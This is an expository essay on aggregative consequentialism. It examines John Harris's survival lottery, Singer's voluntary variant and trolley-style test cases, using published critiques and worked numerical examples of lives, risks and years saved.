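# The survival lottery and trolley problems as tests of aggregative consequentialism

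## Consequentialism, aggregation and the use of test cases

Aggregative consequentialism is the moral view that the right act is the one whose outcome contains the greatest sum of individual well-being. Classical utilitarianism, the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, is the standard example. Critics object that such a view would permit, and even require, killing one person whenever the death saves several others. Since the 1960s, much of the dispute has relied on short invented cases, including a runaway tram, a surgeon short of organs and a public lottery that selects people to die as organ donors.

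### The formula and its three claims

The view fits into one sentence: an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent has a greater sum of individual well-being. In symbols, let w(i, a) be the well-being of person i if the agent does a. The value of the outcome is then

W(a) = w(1, a) + w(2, a) + … + w(n, a)

and a is right if and only if W(a) ≥ W(b) for every alternative b. This differs from the slogan about the greatest happiness of the greatest number. An act that gives ten people one unit of well-being each and costs an eleventh person twenty units benefits the greater number, but it lowers the sum by ten, so the formula counts against it.

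The formula combines three claims, one of which is that only outcomes matter. On this view, a promise made yesterday is not in itself a reason to act today, and breaking it is bad only because of the disappointment or distrust that follows.

Aggregative consequentialism treats the value of an outcome as a sum of different people's well-being. A unit of well-being has the same value whoever enjoys it, so improving five lives by some amount is exactly five times better than improving one life by that amount. Adding up different people's gains and losses in this way is called *aggregation*. Its most disputed consequence, which *Types of Utilitarianism* openly accepts, is that curing enough mild headaches would be worth more than saving a life. The same text cites speed limits as a sign that most people already aggregate. Very low limits would save lives, but most people judge that the inconvenience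 to many drivers outweighs the lives saved.

The remaining claim is that the ranking of outcomes is *agent-neutral*, meaning that it is the same for every agent. If a world with one murder is better than a world with two, everybody has reason to prefer it, including the person who would have to commit the one murder to bring it about.

One can hold some of these claims without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classical utilitarianism more finely, into eleven claims, and most pairs of them are logically independent. An objection can therefore refute classical utilitarianism as a whole without refuting most of its claims.

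Suppose six people would each have the same amount of well-being, L, over the rest of their lives if they survived. An agent can kill one of them to save the other five, or hold back and let the five die. Neither choice affects anyone else. Killing leaves a total of 5L and holding back leaves L. The difference is 4L, or what Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, described as "a net saving of four lives". The formula compares only these totals, so the method of killing, the victim's refusal and the origin of the danger matter only if they change somebody's well-being. Because holding back has the smaller total, it is wrong under the formula, and the agent is required to kill, not just allowed to.

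Consequentialists disagree about whether to count the well-being that an act actually produces or the well-being that the agent should expect from it. On the second view, each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability, so a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives (100 expected lives) beats a 50 per cent chance of saving 150 (75 expected lives). The test cases mostly avoid this dispute because the outcomes are stipulated and the agent knows them.

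### Killing, constraints and risk

To kill is to cause a death, and to let die is to fail to prevent one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a person who holds a baby's head under water until it drowns kills it, while a person who sees a baby lying face down in a puddle and does nothing lets it die. Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) describes the relevant kind of letting happen more exactly, as a case in which a sequence of events is already under way and the agent could step in to stop it but does not.

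This contrast is separate from whether someone moves or keeps still and from whether they intend the harm, though it is easily confused with both. In Foot's example, an actor who stays at home spoils the play and does not merely allow others to spoil it. A man may let a child drown because he wants the inheritance, and a driver may kill a pedestrian without meaning to. An aggregative consequentialist gives the distinction no weight in itself, because the death reduces the total by the same amount either way.

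A *constraint* is a moral bar on doing something to a person even when doing it would produce a better outcome. If there is a constraint against killing the innocent, nobody may kill one innocent person to stop a murderer from killing two. Frances Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, stresses that a constraint takes priority over the greater good rather than just weighing heavily against it, so an agent may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect the constraint. Kamm's opponents can agree that killing innocent people is terrible, but they conclude that there should be as little of it as possible, so an agent may have to kill once to prevent several killings by others. Deontologists, who accept constraints, reject that inference, though not all of them treat constraints as absolute. Piers Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes *threshold* constraints, which hold only up to a certain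 point, so killing one person might be wrong when it would save five but permissible when it would save a very large number.

In the cases that involve chance, it matters when an arrangement is assessed. Judging it *ex ante* means looking at each person's prospects beforehand, while judging it *ex post* means looking at what finally happens to each person. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* contains an example in which the two give different results. The authorities must release a hazard over either Florida or California. In Florida, one known man, Bob Johnson, will certainly lose a leg. In California, forty million people will be exposed to a small risk of death, and exactly one of them will die. If the risk is equal for all, each Californian beforehand faces a one in forty million chance of death, which is a much smaller burden than the certain loss of a leg. Afterwards, however, one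 Californian has died, which is a greater loss than Bob's leg.

The difference matters to contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if it is barred by principles no one could reasonably reject, and who therefore compare individuals' complaints. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* sets out and then attacks the *ex ante* version, on which the person who stands to lose most in expected value, here Johnson, has the strongest claim. An aggregative consequentialist reaches the same answer whether judging by the risks or by the outcome. Forty million risks of death, each one in forty million, add up to one expected death, one person does die, and a death is a greater loss than a leg. In general, the sum of everyone's expected well-being equals the expected sum of their well-being, so the timing of the judgement cannot change which option ranks higher.

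*Ex ante* reasoning can still help consequentialists persuade people. *Objections to Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, says that a policy of killing one to save five is five times as likely to save a given person's life as to end it. That holds only if the person is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. The odds are different for someone who knows that he is healthy and that his neighbour's kidneys are failing.

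### A counterexample as an argument

A test case supports an argument against a general theory by way of a judgement about one imagined act. With the surgeon as the example, the argument runs:

1. If aggregative consequentialism is true, a surgeon may kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five dying patients.
2. The surgeon may not do this.
3. Therefore aggregative consequentialism is false.

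The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the argument depends on whether both are true. The first depends on the details of the case. In a real hospital the news would get out, patients would stay away, and the operation might well reduce total well-being. Critics therefore add that the five will recover fully, that the source of the organs will stay secret, and that the surgeon knows all this with near certainty. These additions make the case less believable, but without them a consequentialist could condemn the operation on grounds of well-being alone, and the case would not test consequentialism. The second premise rests on the reader's own moral judgement.

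Consequentialists have three possible replies. They may deny the implication, and so the first premise. Surgeons who believe they have found the rare beneficial murder are usually wrong, and *Objections to Utilitarianism* points out that an agent in this position generally has no good basis for discounting the usual risk of disaster. Many utilitarians add that their formula is a standard for judging acts, not a method for choosing them. People who tried to calculate the sum before every decision would make serious mistakes, so a good utilitarian surgeon would follow a firm rule against killing patients. This reply largely explains why the theory is less alarming in practice than on paper, but it does not fully answer the case as stipulated, in which the surgeon knows that the killing would produce the greater sum. The formula still counts that killing as right, even if a surgeon with good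 habits would never do it.

A consequentialist may instead reject the judgement expressed in the second premise. On this reply, the operation would be right in the imagined circumstances, and the horror it provokes is a poor guide to whether it is. The usual explanation is that moral reactions developed in ordinary life, where killing a patient is almost never beneficial, and persist when the story removes everything that normally makes them appropriate. Another is that we imagine the single victim more vividly than the five patients. These explanations do not settle how much trust such reactions deserve, since a reaction can arise in these ways and still be correct.

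The last reply is to revise the theory. The argument shows only that the theory's claims are not all true, so a consequentialist can look for one to give up. One proposal changes the account of value so that a killing is a worse event than a death from illness, and bad enough to outweigh five such deaths. Critics respond with a variant, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which the five patients need organs because they are victims of attempted murder. If they die there will be five killings, and if the surgeon operates there will be one, so the revised theory again favours the operation, which still seems wrong to most people. A further revision drops agent-neutrality, the third claim in the original formula, so that the surgeon may rank the world in which he himself kills as worse while an onlooker ranks it as better. This matches the common verdict, but some philosophers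 would no longer call the result consequentialism.

Defenders can also argue that rival theories have implications just as hard to accept. This bears on which theory to prefer overall, but it refutes neither premise.

### Why the cases come in pairs

A single case can show that something is wrong without showing what. The surgeon kills, uses a person's body, ignores a refusal and betrays a patient's trust, and any of these could explain the reader's reaction. Philosophers therefore build a second case as close as possible to the first and change one feature. Kamm compares such cases to scientific experiments, and they are artificial for the same reason laboratory conditions are. Foot built her best-known pair this way. She first compared a judge who could stop a bloody riot by framing an innocent man with an airline pilot choosing which area to crash into. To make the cases more alike, she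 replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram, who has five men on one track and one on the other. She also gave the rioters five hostages, so that both cases set one life against five.

Aggregative consequentialism must give the same verdict on any two cases with the same sums, so matching the numbers in the surgeon and tram driver cases makes them a test of the theory. Anyone who finds one killing permissible and the other wrong disagrees with the theory, even before knowing which feature explains the difference. The two cases also suggest that people who condemn the surgeon do not refuse to count lives altogether, because the same people usually think the tram driver may turn.

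Philosophers also use pairs of cases to argue against a moral distinction between killing and letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* takes as its classic example a pair that James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones comes to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Most people see no moral difference between the two men, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

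Critics have disputed both whether the cases match and what follows from them. Scott Hill argued that the cases differ in more than one respect, because Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, whereas Smith could not merely let him die. Warren Quinn objected that the claim worth defending, which the pair does not test, is that killing is harder to *justify* than letting die. That claim can be true even if a wholly unjustified killing and a wholly unjustified letting die are equally blameworthy. Quinn compared this to the police, who may enter a home on grounds that would not justify a neighbour's entry, although an unjustified police break-in is no better than a neighbour's.

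Shelly Kagan objects to the method itself. Rachels's inference depends on the assumption that if a feature ever matters, it will make a difference in every pair that varies it and holds the rest fixed. That would be true if an act's moral status were a sum to which each feature contributed a fixed amount, but features may combine in other ways. If two of them multiply, for instance, one will make no difference where the other is zero and a large difference elsewhere. Kamm similarly holds that the same property can have different effects in different contexts. A well-matched pair that really differs in moral status still shows that the varied feature matters at least there, but a pair with no difference does not show that the feature never matters.

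### The principal cases

- The survival lottery, which John Harris proposed in 1975, replaces the surgeon's private decision with a public rule: a random draw selects the healthy person whose organs will save others.
- A voluntary lottery adds the prior consent of everyone who takes part.
- The scarce drug removes the killing. A doctor can give a whole supply to one patient or a fifth of it to each of five, so only the numbers differ, and John Taurek questioned whether even they should count.
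- Tram Driver and Judge hold the numbers fixed and vary the alternative to killing one: the driver would otherwise kill five, and the judge would let a mob kill them.
- Surgeon makes the victim's body the source of the rescue.
- Bystander puts a passer-by in the driver's place, so that the choice lies between killing one person and letting five die.
- Loop adds a stretch of track that leads back to the five, and now only the one person's body can stop the trolley.
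- Footbridge changes what moves: the agent topples a man into the trolley's path instead of turning the trolley towards him.

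## The survival lottery

John Harris defended the lottery in *The Survival Lottery*, published in the journal *Philosophy* in 1975. The surgeon with five dying patients acts alone and in secret, whereas Harris asks what would change if a whole society adopted the practice openly and gave everyone the same chance of being chosen to die. He has two patients argue for the scheme, and much of the article consists of objections and the answers they would give.

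### The patients' argument

In Harris's story surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Y needs a heart and Z needs lungs, and the hospital has neither. Most people would say that the doctors cannot save these two, who will die of natural causes. Y and Z reply that this is not strictly true, because plenty of healthy people are walking about with hearts and lungs. If the doctors killed one of them, A, both patients would live. Their argument has five steps:

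1. A doctor who withholds treatment from a patient, and so lets the patient die, kills that patient.
2. If the doctors refuse to kill A, they withhold treatment from Y and Z in the same way.
3. Y and Z are as innocent as A, since none of the three has done anything to deserve death.
4. The doctors will therefore kill innocent people whatever they do: one if they operate, two if they refuse.
5. When every option involves killing the innocent, the doctors should choose the one that kills fewest.

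An aggregative consequentialist does not need most of this argument, because saving two lives at the loss of one is enough to justify the killing. The rest is meant to show readers who accept a constraint against killing that their constraint does not rule it out. Y and Z say they would accept even an absolute ban on killing the innocent. In their view, the doctors will break the ban whether they kill one person or let Y and Z die, so the choice can depend only on the number of lives saved.

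### The draw

Harris agrees that doctors should not pull people off the street whenever two patients need organs. The practice would terrify the victims, the witnesses and everyone else, and it would give doctors enormous power. A could also ask why he in particular had to die. Y and Z therefore propose that everyone receive a number. When doctors had two or more patients whom transplants could save, and no natural death had provided the organs, they would ask a central computer for a donor. The computer would pick a suitable person at random, and the doctors would kill that person.

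The computer, rather than the doctors, chooses the victim at random, so nobody dies because they happened to walk past a hospital. The answer to A's question is that his number was drawn, and it could have been anyone's. Harris admits that other abuses would remain possible. A dishonest programmer could rig the draw, and somebody would still have to fetch unwilling donors.

Y and Z allow one exception. They think it would be unjust to kill the abstemious B to save W, whose smoking caused his lung cancer, and X, whose drinking destroyed his liver. Adding up well-being does not support this exception, because it ignores desert, and W and X might gain as much from another twenty years of life as two patients who had always been careful. A consequentialist would have to defend the exception by its effects, and could cite Peter Singer's remark, quoted in Green's *Harris's Modest Proposal* (1979),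 that pooling the risk of bad health weakens the incentive to avoid it. Harris appeals to fairness instead, and he concedes that doctors would often find it agonisingly hard to decide how far a patient was to blame, let alone to decide in time.

Harris also imagines space travellers who find a planet where people already live under the scheme. Nobody there has an absolute right to life, but everyone does whatever will let the most people live long and happy lives. A person who ran away when his number came up might count as a murderer. Harris thinks we could respect their morality, whether or not we wanted to live among them. This is a weaker claim than saying they are right, since one can respect a sincere and orderly way of life while thinking it mistaken.

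### Lives, risks and years of life

Harris says the scheme might cut untimely deaths enough to raise everyone's chance of reaching old age, but he gives no figures. Suppose that in a population of one million, 300 people a year die of organ failure, and each donor can save two of them. Doctors kill 150 donors and save all 300 patients. Deaths fall from 300 to 150 a year, and the average yearly risk from 3 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000.

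This assumes that every operation works. If a transplant succeeds with probability p, the year's deaths are the 150 donors plus the patients whose operations fail:

150 + 300(1 − p) = 450 − 300p

The total number of deaths is below 300 only if the success rate, p, is greater than one half. At a success rate of 80 per cent, 210 people die. At 50 per cent, the doctors save 150 patients by killing 150 healthy people, so 300 people still die.

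A lower average does not mean a lower risk for everyone, either. Suppose half the population comes from healthy families and has a yearly risk of organ failure of 0.5 in 10,000, while the other half has a risk of 5.5 in 10,000. That again makes 300 deaths, 25 in the first half and 275 in the second. Under the lottery everybody faces the same risk of 1.5 in 10,000, which is much lower than before for the high-risk half but three times as high for the low-risk half. The scheme can still increase total well-being, but the claim that it would improve everyone's prospects is false in this population.

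Counting lives also differs from counting well-being. Counting years of life roughly shows the difference, assuming that everyone who survives lives in good health to 80 and that a year is worth the same at any age.

| Donor's age | Age of both recipients | Net lives saved | Net years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | +1 | +50 |
| 30 | 55 | +1 | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | +1 | −30 |

In the last row, the donor loses 50 years and the two recipients gain 10 each. The killing leaves one more survivor but 30 fewer years of life in total, so an aggregative consequentialist should oppose it. In general, killing one person to save two increases the total years of life only if the recipients together gain more years than the donor loses. Since organ failure is more common among the old, cases like the last row would probably be frequent.

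Harris also notices that a lottery which mostly rescued old people would produce a society dominated by them. He answers that programmers could set the computer to maintain whatever age distribution people think best. But a computer set to produce the greatest sum of well-being would not give everyone an equal chance. It would select a healthy 75-year-old as a donor before a 30-year-old, and someone without dependants before a parent of four. In *Therapeutic Homicide*, Leiman (1983) imagines A protesting that he is an academic, far more valuable to society than many others, and demanding a new lottery among only the least valuable people. Leiman intends this as an objection to Harris, but an aggregative consequentialist cannot dismiss the protest if A's survival really would make other people better off.

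The equal draw therefore seems to come from an idea of fairness that the formula does not contain. *The Elimination of Morality* (Maclean 1993), a book-length attack on utilitarian medical ethics, goes further and calls the lottery irrelevant. Maclean says that Harris's reasoning would make it right to kill A without any draw, and that the draw serves mainly to reduce the public's terror. Harris later called her analysis perverse. Her analysis is accurate about the patients' opening argument, which reaches its conclusion before anyone mentions a lottery, but their later appeals to equal treatment depend on including everybody in the lottery.

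### Fear and distress

The most obvious objection to the scheme is that nobody would feel safe, since anyone could be chosen to die at any time. Harris replies that the chance of being chosen might be smaller than the chance of dying on the roads, which does not worry most people, and that lives might be more secure under the scheme.

This answers anyone who overestimates the scheme's danger, but it does not settle how much harm the fear would do, because fear makes people worse off whether or not it is in proportion to the risk. Suppose that donors and patients in the population of one million all have 40 years left to live. The lottery then saves a net 150 lives a year, or 6,000 years of life, which is a little over two days per person each year. If dread of the draw harmed the average person more than losing two good days a year would, the scheme would do more harm than good. Y and Z could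 fairly add that people already fear organ failure and would have less reason to under the lottery.

Harris concedes that seizing unwilling donors would distress everyone involved, and that perhaps only long education or propaganda could overcome the public's abhorrence. His patients call this abhorrence squeamishness and say that people die because of it. All deaths cause distress, they argue, and the lottery would mean fewer deaths. It would halve the deaths in the example, so total distress would fall unless a killing caused more than twice as much distress as a death from illness. It might well do so, because a family that watches officials take away a healthy daughter suffers differently from a family at a hospital bedside. Even then, a consequentialist would have to weigh the extra distress against 150 lives.

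### Individuality, fate and decency

Other objections concern the attitude behind the scheme. One is that it treats people as interchangeable units, whose value lies in keeping the number of healthy units high. Y and Z ask in return why A's individuality deserves more respect than theirs. Maclean objects that killing A would treat him only as the owner of a useful heart and lungs. A critic can hold this without thinking that A deserves more respect, because if the doctors leave A alone, Y and Z die but nobody has treated them as a supply of organs.

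Another objection is that doctors should not play God by redistributing the chances that fate has handed out. Harris answers that if we can change what happens, then deciding not to also determines what happens. Leiman thinks this would justify almost any crime, since anyone who could rob a bank for the poor and does not has also determined what happens. Harris is right that leaving A alone is a choice, but Leiman's example shows that this does not establish whether that choice is as bad as killing him.

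Y and Z also complain that they must die merely because they were unlucky enough to fall ill. Singer (1977) defends them in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, arguing that dying of kidney disease is arbitrary and unfair too, and that inflicting one such death is neither arbitrary nor unfair if it is the only way to prevent four. Leiman objects that there has already been a natural lottery, which A won. If Y and Z may demand a second draw because they disliked the result of the first, A may demand a third when he loses the second. Trammell and Wren (1977), in *Fairness, Utility and Survival*, had already tried to refute Harris by deriving an endless series of lotteries.

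Green replies that Trammell and Wren considered only redistributions that save no additional lives. The second draw reduces the deaths from two to one, but a third would only change who dies, so there is a reason to stop after the second. Green is right about this, but bad luck then plays little part in the argument. A single patient who needs a heart has been just as unlucky as Y, yet the scheme would not help that patient, because killing one person to save one other does not reduce the number of deaths.

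Harris also considers people who refuse to make such calculations because they think only a corrupted mind would make them. He calls this an Orwellian stand on common decency and finds versions of it in Noam Chomsky and Stuart Hampshire. Y and Z think their plan is the most humane one available. They regard a bare refusal to discuss it as the product of a closed mind, and they say that any reasoned defence of decency must appeal to something like respect for human life, which they share. But someone may hold that respect for a life rules out taking it even to save others, and Y and Z cannot share that idea without giving up their plan.

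### Self-defence and the duty to die

Harris thinks the most promising objection is that we are committed to a right of self-defence. If I may kill A to save Y and Z, then somebody may kill me to save P and Q. Anyone who rejects the second killing should not support the first. Harris sees something paradoxical in this objection, since by hypothesis the lottery gives everyone a better chance of a long life. People who reject it to protect their own lives would be choosing the greater danger. Y and Z also claim a right of self-defence, because if they die, others live on "over their dead bodies", just as Y and Z can live only if someone else dies.

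The patients' claim to be defending themselves is weak. Leiman points out that they would be the aggressors, while A does no more to them than any other healthy person who goes on living. Maclean distinguishes self-defence from self-preservation. A woman who stabs the man strangling her is both defending herself and preserving her life. In a harder case, the people in a house shoot a deaf postman who is about to open a gate that will set off a murderer's bomb. Some would call that self-defence against the murderer, who is using the postman, although Maclean accepts that others would disagree. A is not attacking anyone, and nobody is using him to attack. He could count as a threat to Y and Z only because he has organs they could use, and then everyone with compatible organs would be threatening them too.

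Harris's point about the paradox is better, but it concerns the time before the draw, when each person may have reason to welcome a scheme that lowers the risk of death. After the draw, the question is what others may do to one particular person who wants to live. That he had good odds beforehand does not imply that he must accept being killed, especially if nobody asked whether he wanted to take part.

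The appeal to self-defence rests on the feeling that nobody should have to give up his life for others. Harris accepts that his imagined society would make saintliness compulsory. Morillo (1976), in *As Sure as Shooting*, suggested that our own society may already demand it of people eligible for the military draft. Green found the comparison misleading, arguing that conscription is more reasonably seen as a risk people run to avoid a greater harm. But most people in the lottery also only run a risk. The two differ more clearly once the state has picked someone, because a conscript may come home and the army does not need him to die, whereas the doctors can save their patients only by killing the donor.

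In de Beaufort's tribute, *Intellectual Lightening* (2024), Søren Holm writes a mock referee's report on Harris's article and criticizes Harris for not asking whether a society can require saintliness in the first place. Many philosophers hold that saintly acts are by definition *supererogatory*, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. Aggregative consequentialism has no such category, since it treats any act that fails to produce the greatest available sum as wrong. Harris's remark about saintliness therefore describes the theory fairly, and readers who think that no one has a duty to give up his life for others have a reason to reject the theory as well as the lottery.

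### Intention

A critic may also object that nobody wants Y and Z dead, while Y and Z intend to kill A. Harris has them answer that A's death is not part of their plan. They only want to use some of his organs, and if he cannot live without them, that is his bad luck. They would be delighted if artificial organs would work instead.

Hanink (1976), in *On the Survival Lottery*, took the objection seriously. He proposed that the relevant difference might be that Y and Z cannot have A killed without intentionally seeking his death, while a physician can fail to save Y and Z without intentionally seeking theirs. Harris's reply, *Hanink on the Survival Lottery* (1978), begins by quoting this contrast. The claim about the physician is plausible, because a doctor who would gladly use a heart that became available does not aim at the patients' deaths. It is less clear whether someone could really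 take a person's heart and lungs without aiming at his death, or whether saying so is a verbal trick.

Leiman and Maclean both think Y and Z's argument is a trick. Leiman compares the patients to a gunslinger who shoots a sheriff through the heart and says he was only doing target practice. Maclean imagines a man who poisons his rich uncle and pleads that he bore him no malice and would have been happy to inherit some other way. Her case shows that killing without ill will can be murder. It is less effective against Y and Z's exact claim, because the nephew needs his uncle dead to inherit, while Y and Z need only the organs. The tram cases raise more sharply the question of how close a death must be to a plan before it counts as intended. Maclean suspects that Harris was making fun of the doctrine of double effect, and the patients' flippancy supports her.

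### Is refusing to kill A a way of killing Y and Z?

Nearly every reply so far relies on the claim that the doctors will kill Y and Z if they leave A alone. Harris says that critics who object that the lottery involves killing beg the question, because the dispute is about whether failing to save people is also killing. Y and Z also beg the question if they simply assert that failing to save people is killing.

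Y and Z support the claim with the example of a doctor who neglects a patient. Such a doctor does seem as bad as a killer, but the treatment was available and it was the doctor's job to give it. The doctors in Harris's story argue along these lines that someone is responsible for a death he could have prevented only if he ought to have prevented it by the means available. They add that they ought never to kill the innocent. Y and Z accept the principle about responsibility, but reply that *if* the doctors ought on balance to kill one person to save two, then they are responsible for the deaths that follow when they refuse.

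That conditional is correct, but it cannot support the lottery. It makes responsibility for Y's and Z's deaths depend on a prior duty to kill A, so that responsibility cannot be used to prove the duty. Y and Z could instead use "kill" in a purely causal sense, in which anyone who could have prevented a death and did not has killed. The doctors then kill someone whatever they decide. But people who accept a constraint against killing do not mean to forbid killing in that sense, so they have no reason to move from step 4 to step 5.

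Harris's article establishes that critics who object that killing is worse than letting die depend on that distinction and should be able to defend it, not merely repeat it. He challenges the absolutist to find a morally relevant difference between "positive and negative killing". Leiman doubts that any single answer will cover all cases. A mother who deliberately starves her baby is as bad as one who stabs it. But if two travellers in a desert have only enough water for one, and the owner drinks it, he has not murdered his companion, as he would have by cutting the man's throat. On this view, the weight of the distinction depends on what people owe one another, and Harris would have to show that doctors owe their patients someone else's organs.

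In the same 2024 tribute, the medical ethicist Raanan Gillon reports asking Harris whether he really thought allowing someone to die was as objectionable as killing. Harris answered that he did. Gillon notes that Harris also thought it too demanding to hold individuals fully responsible for every harm they could have prevented. Gillon sees a tension between the two statements because we do hold people fully responsible for murder.

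Some moral traditions reject step 5. Leiman cites the Tosefta, an early collection of Jewish law, on a group of men whose enemies threaten to kill them all unless they hand one over. They must all die rather than give up a single person, however large the group. In the Jerusalem Talmud, Rabbi Johanan allows the group to surrender a man whom the enemy has named, and Leiman suggests that the difference lies in who selects the victim. If that is right, a random draw does not excuse Harris's doctors. The illness of Y and Z does not distinguish A from any other healthy person, so those who run the lottery have to arrange the selection themselves.

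### Drawing donors only from the sick

A more limited objection is that even if killing to save lives is acceptable, it need not involve healthy people. Y needs a heart but has good lungs, which would save Z.

| Choice | Dies | Survives |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Y and Z | A |
| Kill A for both patients | A | Y and Z |
| Kill Y and give Z the lungs | Y | A and Z |

Two of the three people live whether the doctors kill A or Y, so including A saves no extra lives. The same holds for the population of one million. If 150 of the patients need hearts and 150 need lungs, the doctors can kill one patient from each matching pair, and 150 people die instead of 300, just as when the donors are healthy. Including healthy people would help only if a healthy donor could save more people than a patient could, for example because illness had damaged the organs that other patients need. Other considerations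 favour the smaller pool, because healthy people would have nothing to fear from it and the donors would lose only the few weeks or months they had left.

Y and Z appeal to their right to equal concern and respect rather than to numbers. They say that limiting the draw to the sick would violate this right by treating the unlucky as a class whose lives matter less. They also reject the suggestion that they have nothing to lose because they are dying anyway, since they would face the same small risk as everyone else if society adopted their lottery.

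The second part of this answer is circular. Whether Y and Z are going to die anyway depends on which scheme society adopts, and that is the question in dispute. Compared with having no lottery, the smaller pool gives the sick an even chance of life instead of certain death and leaves the healthy no worse off.

The appeal to equal concern has more force as a complaint about how the risk is spread. In the sick-only scheme each patient has a one in two chance of dying on the operating table, and each healthy person has none. In the general lottery nobody's chance is much above 1.5 in 10,000. Someone who judges the schemes *ex ante*, by the greatest risk either imposes on any one person, should prefer the general lottery. A critic can answer that equal concern does not require equal exposure to being killed, and that the smaller pool selects patients because they have least to lose, which does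 not deny their equal worth. Either way, the dispute is about fairness between people. Aggregative consequentialism gives no weight to the spread of risk in itself, and it will usually favour the smaller pool once it counts fear and years of life. Harris wrote that utilitarians ought to support his lottery, but here his patients must rely on a principle that utilitarians need not hold.

Harris also considers taking organs first from people who are dying and whom no transplant could save. He asks how close to death someone must be to qualify, and observes that people may value their last weeks as much as others value longer spans. He suspects that no one can narrow the pool without unfair discrimination. A consequentialist does not need a sharp boundary, however, because they can count the loss of forty years as greater than the loss of a week. According to Leiman, Harris later changed his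 mind and, in *Violence and Responsibility* (1980), confined the lottery to the dying, partly to avoid discriminating against the healthy.

### The charge of murder and Harris's later account

Maclean thinks the debate about killing and letting die starts too late. The doctors can let Y and Z die only if they are able to save them, and the doctors say they are not. They know they could physically cut out A's heart, but killing him is morally out of the question, so his organs are no more available than if he did not exist. When Harris says that organs *are* available, he has already assumed that killing A is an option.

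This explains why the doctors may reject the scheme without being irrational, but Y and Z can still ask why killing A is out of the question. Maclean answers that it would indisputably be murder. She thinks people can sensibly dispute whether some killings are murder, such as a doctor's mercy killing of a gravely disabled newborn. But she finds no consideration that would make it intelligible to deny that killing A is murder, and she concludes that Harris's position is not coherent as a moral one.

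That conclusion goes too far. The people of Harris's imaginary planet could defend their practice by pointing to lives saved, equal risks and concern for the sick. Those are moral reasons even if they are bad ones, and we can understand people who say that the ordinary concept of murder should change to accommodate them. In *The elimination of morality*, a reply named after Maclean's book, Harris (1995) accused her of protecting her attitudes from criticism. He argued that slave owners could have defended their attitude to slaves in the same way. He added that maximising the number of lives saved expresses equal concern for each person, because it puts what happens to people ahead of a self-centred interest in keeping one's hands clean.

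In *Organ transplants*, a letter to *The Independent*, Harris (1994) corrected the impression that he wanted governments to run such a lottery. He wrote that his article was "a philosophical argument about the nature of utilitarian theory" and had never been a plan for dealing with the shortage of organs. He proposed instead to treat the organs of the dead as public property and to allow a limited market in organs from living donors, with a single public buyer who would distribute them by need.

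In his 1995 reply, Harris wrote that he still stood by all the arguments in the paper and that a survival lottery would not be morally objectionable, though he added that saying this was neither to propose nor to recommend one. An aggregative consequentialist cannot call the lottery unobjectionable without also recommending it if it produces the greatest total value, because the theory then requires it. Harris could do so because, as he also wrote in 1995, he had never claimed to be an orthodox utilitarian and did not think that maximising lives was always right.

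## A lottery that people join by choice

Two years after Harris proposed a compulsory draw, Peter Singer suggested a voluntary one in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*. People would apply to join a kind of mutual benefit society, and only members could receive organs or be killed to provide them. Singer supposes that one donor could save four or five patients, rather than the two in Harris's story, so members seem to have a better chance of reaching old age than non-members.

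Singer offers a voluntary version to critics who call the lottery unfair or think it infringes individual rights. If people join in full knowledge of the terms, he finds it hard to see what complaint they have when their own numbers are drawn. Anyone who finds the scheme abhorrent can stay out. Volunteers would probably dread the draw less than conscripts, which would count in the voluntary scheme's favour under aggregative consequentialism, but the theory does not require that people join by choice.

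### The incentive to stay healthy

Singer still rejects the lottery, on utilitarian grounds. Normally, people who overeat bear the harm to their hearts themselves. Under the lottery, they could get a new heart from a healthier member of the society, and overeating would not make them more likely to be chosen to die. It might even make them less likely to be chosen, since the computer would pass over people whose organs had deteriorated. In the terms of Mill's *On Liberty*, the lottery turns overeating from a self-regarding act into one that affects other people.

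Harris wanted to refuse organs to patients who had brought their illness on themselves. Singer argues that nobody could apply this rule consistently. Smoking contributes to several diseases besides lung cancer, alcohol damages more than the liver, and experts in the 1970s were also warning against sugar, meat and more than two eggs a week. Careless driving, dangerous sports and stressful jobs also leave people needing transplants. The society would therefore have to regulate almost every part of its members' lives or help the imprudent at the expense of the prudent. Singer compares regulation to Prohibition and imagines the Mafia running illicit cake shops. He thinks helping everyone would gradually worsen the community's health until the lottery defeated its purpose of saving lives.

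He gives no figures, and the decline in health would have to be large. Suppose that F people a year suffer fatal organ failure without the lottery, that F′ people do so once it exists, and that each donor saves k patients. The lottery then kills F′/k donors a year and saves everyone else, so deaths exceed the original number only if

F′ > kF

In the population of one million from the previous section, 300 people a year die of organ failure. If each donor saves four patients, the lottery reduces this to 75 deaths. Total deaths would exceed the original 300 only if organ failures rose above 1,200 a year, four times the original number.

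That calculation assumes perfect transplants. With a success rate of p, the same reasoning as in the previous section gives F′(1/k + 1 − p) deaths a year. At a success rate of 80 per cent, and with four patients to a donor, a 2.2-fold rise in organ failures would cancel the benefit. Poorer health would also leave donors with fewer usable organs. If each could supply only two patients, a 43 per cent rise would be enough. Singer's prediction is therefore much more plausible for real medicine than for the perfected transplants he assumes.

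The lottery gives members little incentive to look after their health. Suppose a member's habits add 4 in 10,000 to his yearly risk of organ failure. Outside the society he would bear that whole risk. Inside it, where each donor saves four patients, his habits add 1 in 10,000 to the expected number of deaths. That risk is spread over a million members, so his own share is one in ten billion. But the total harm is also only a quarter of what it was. If his habits are worth a risk of 1 in 10,000 but not one of 4 in 10,000, a utilitarian should think the lottery has made them worthwhile, and so should not count all of the lost prudence as a loss.

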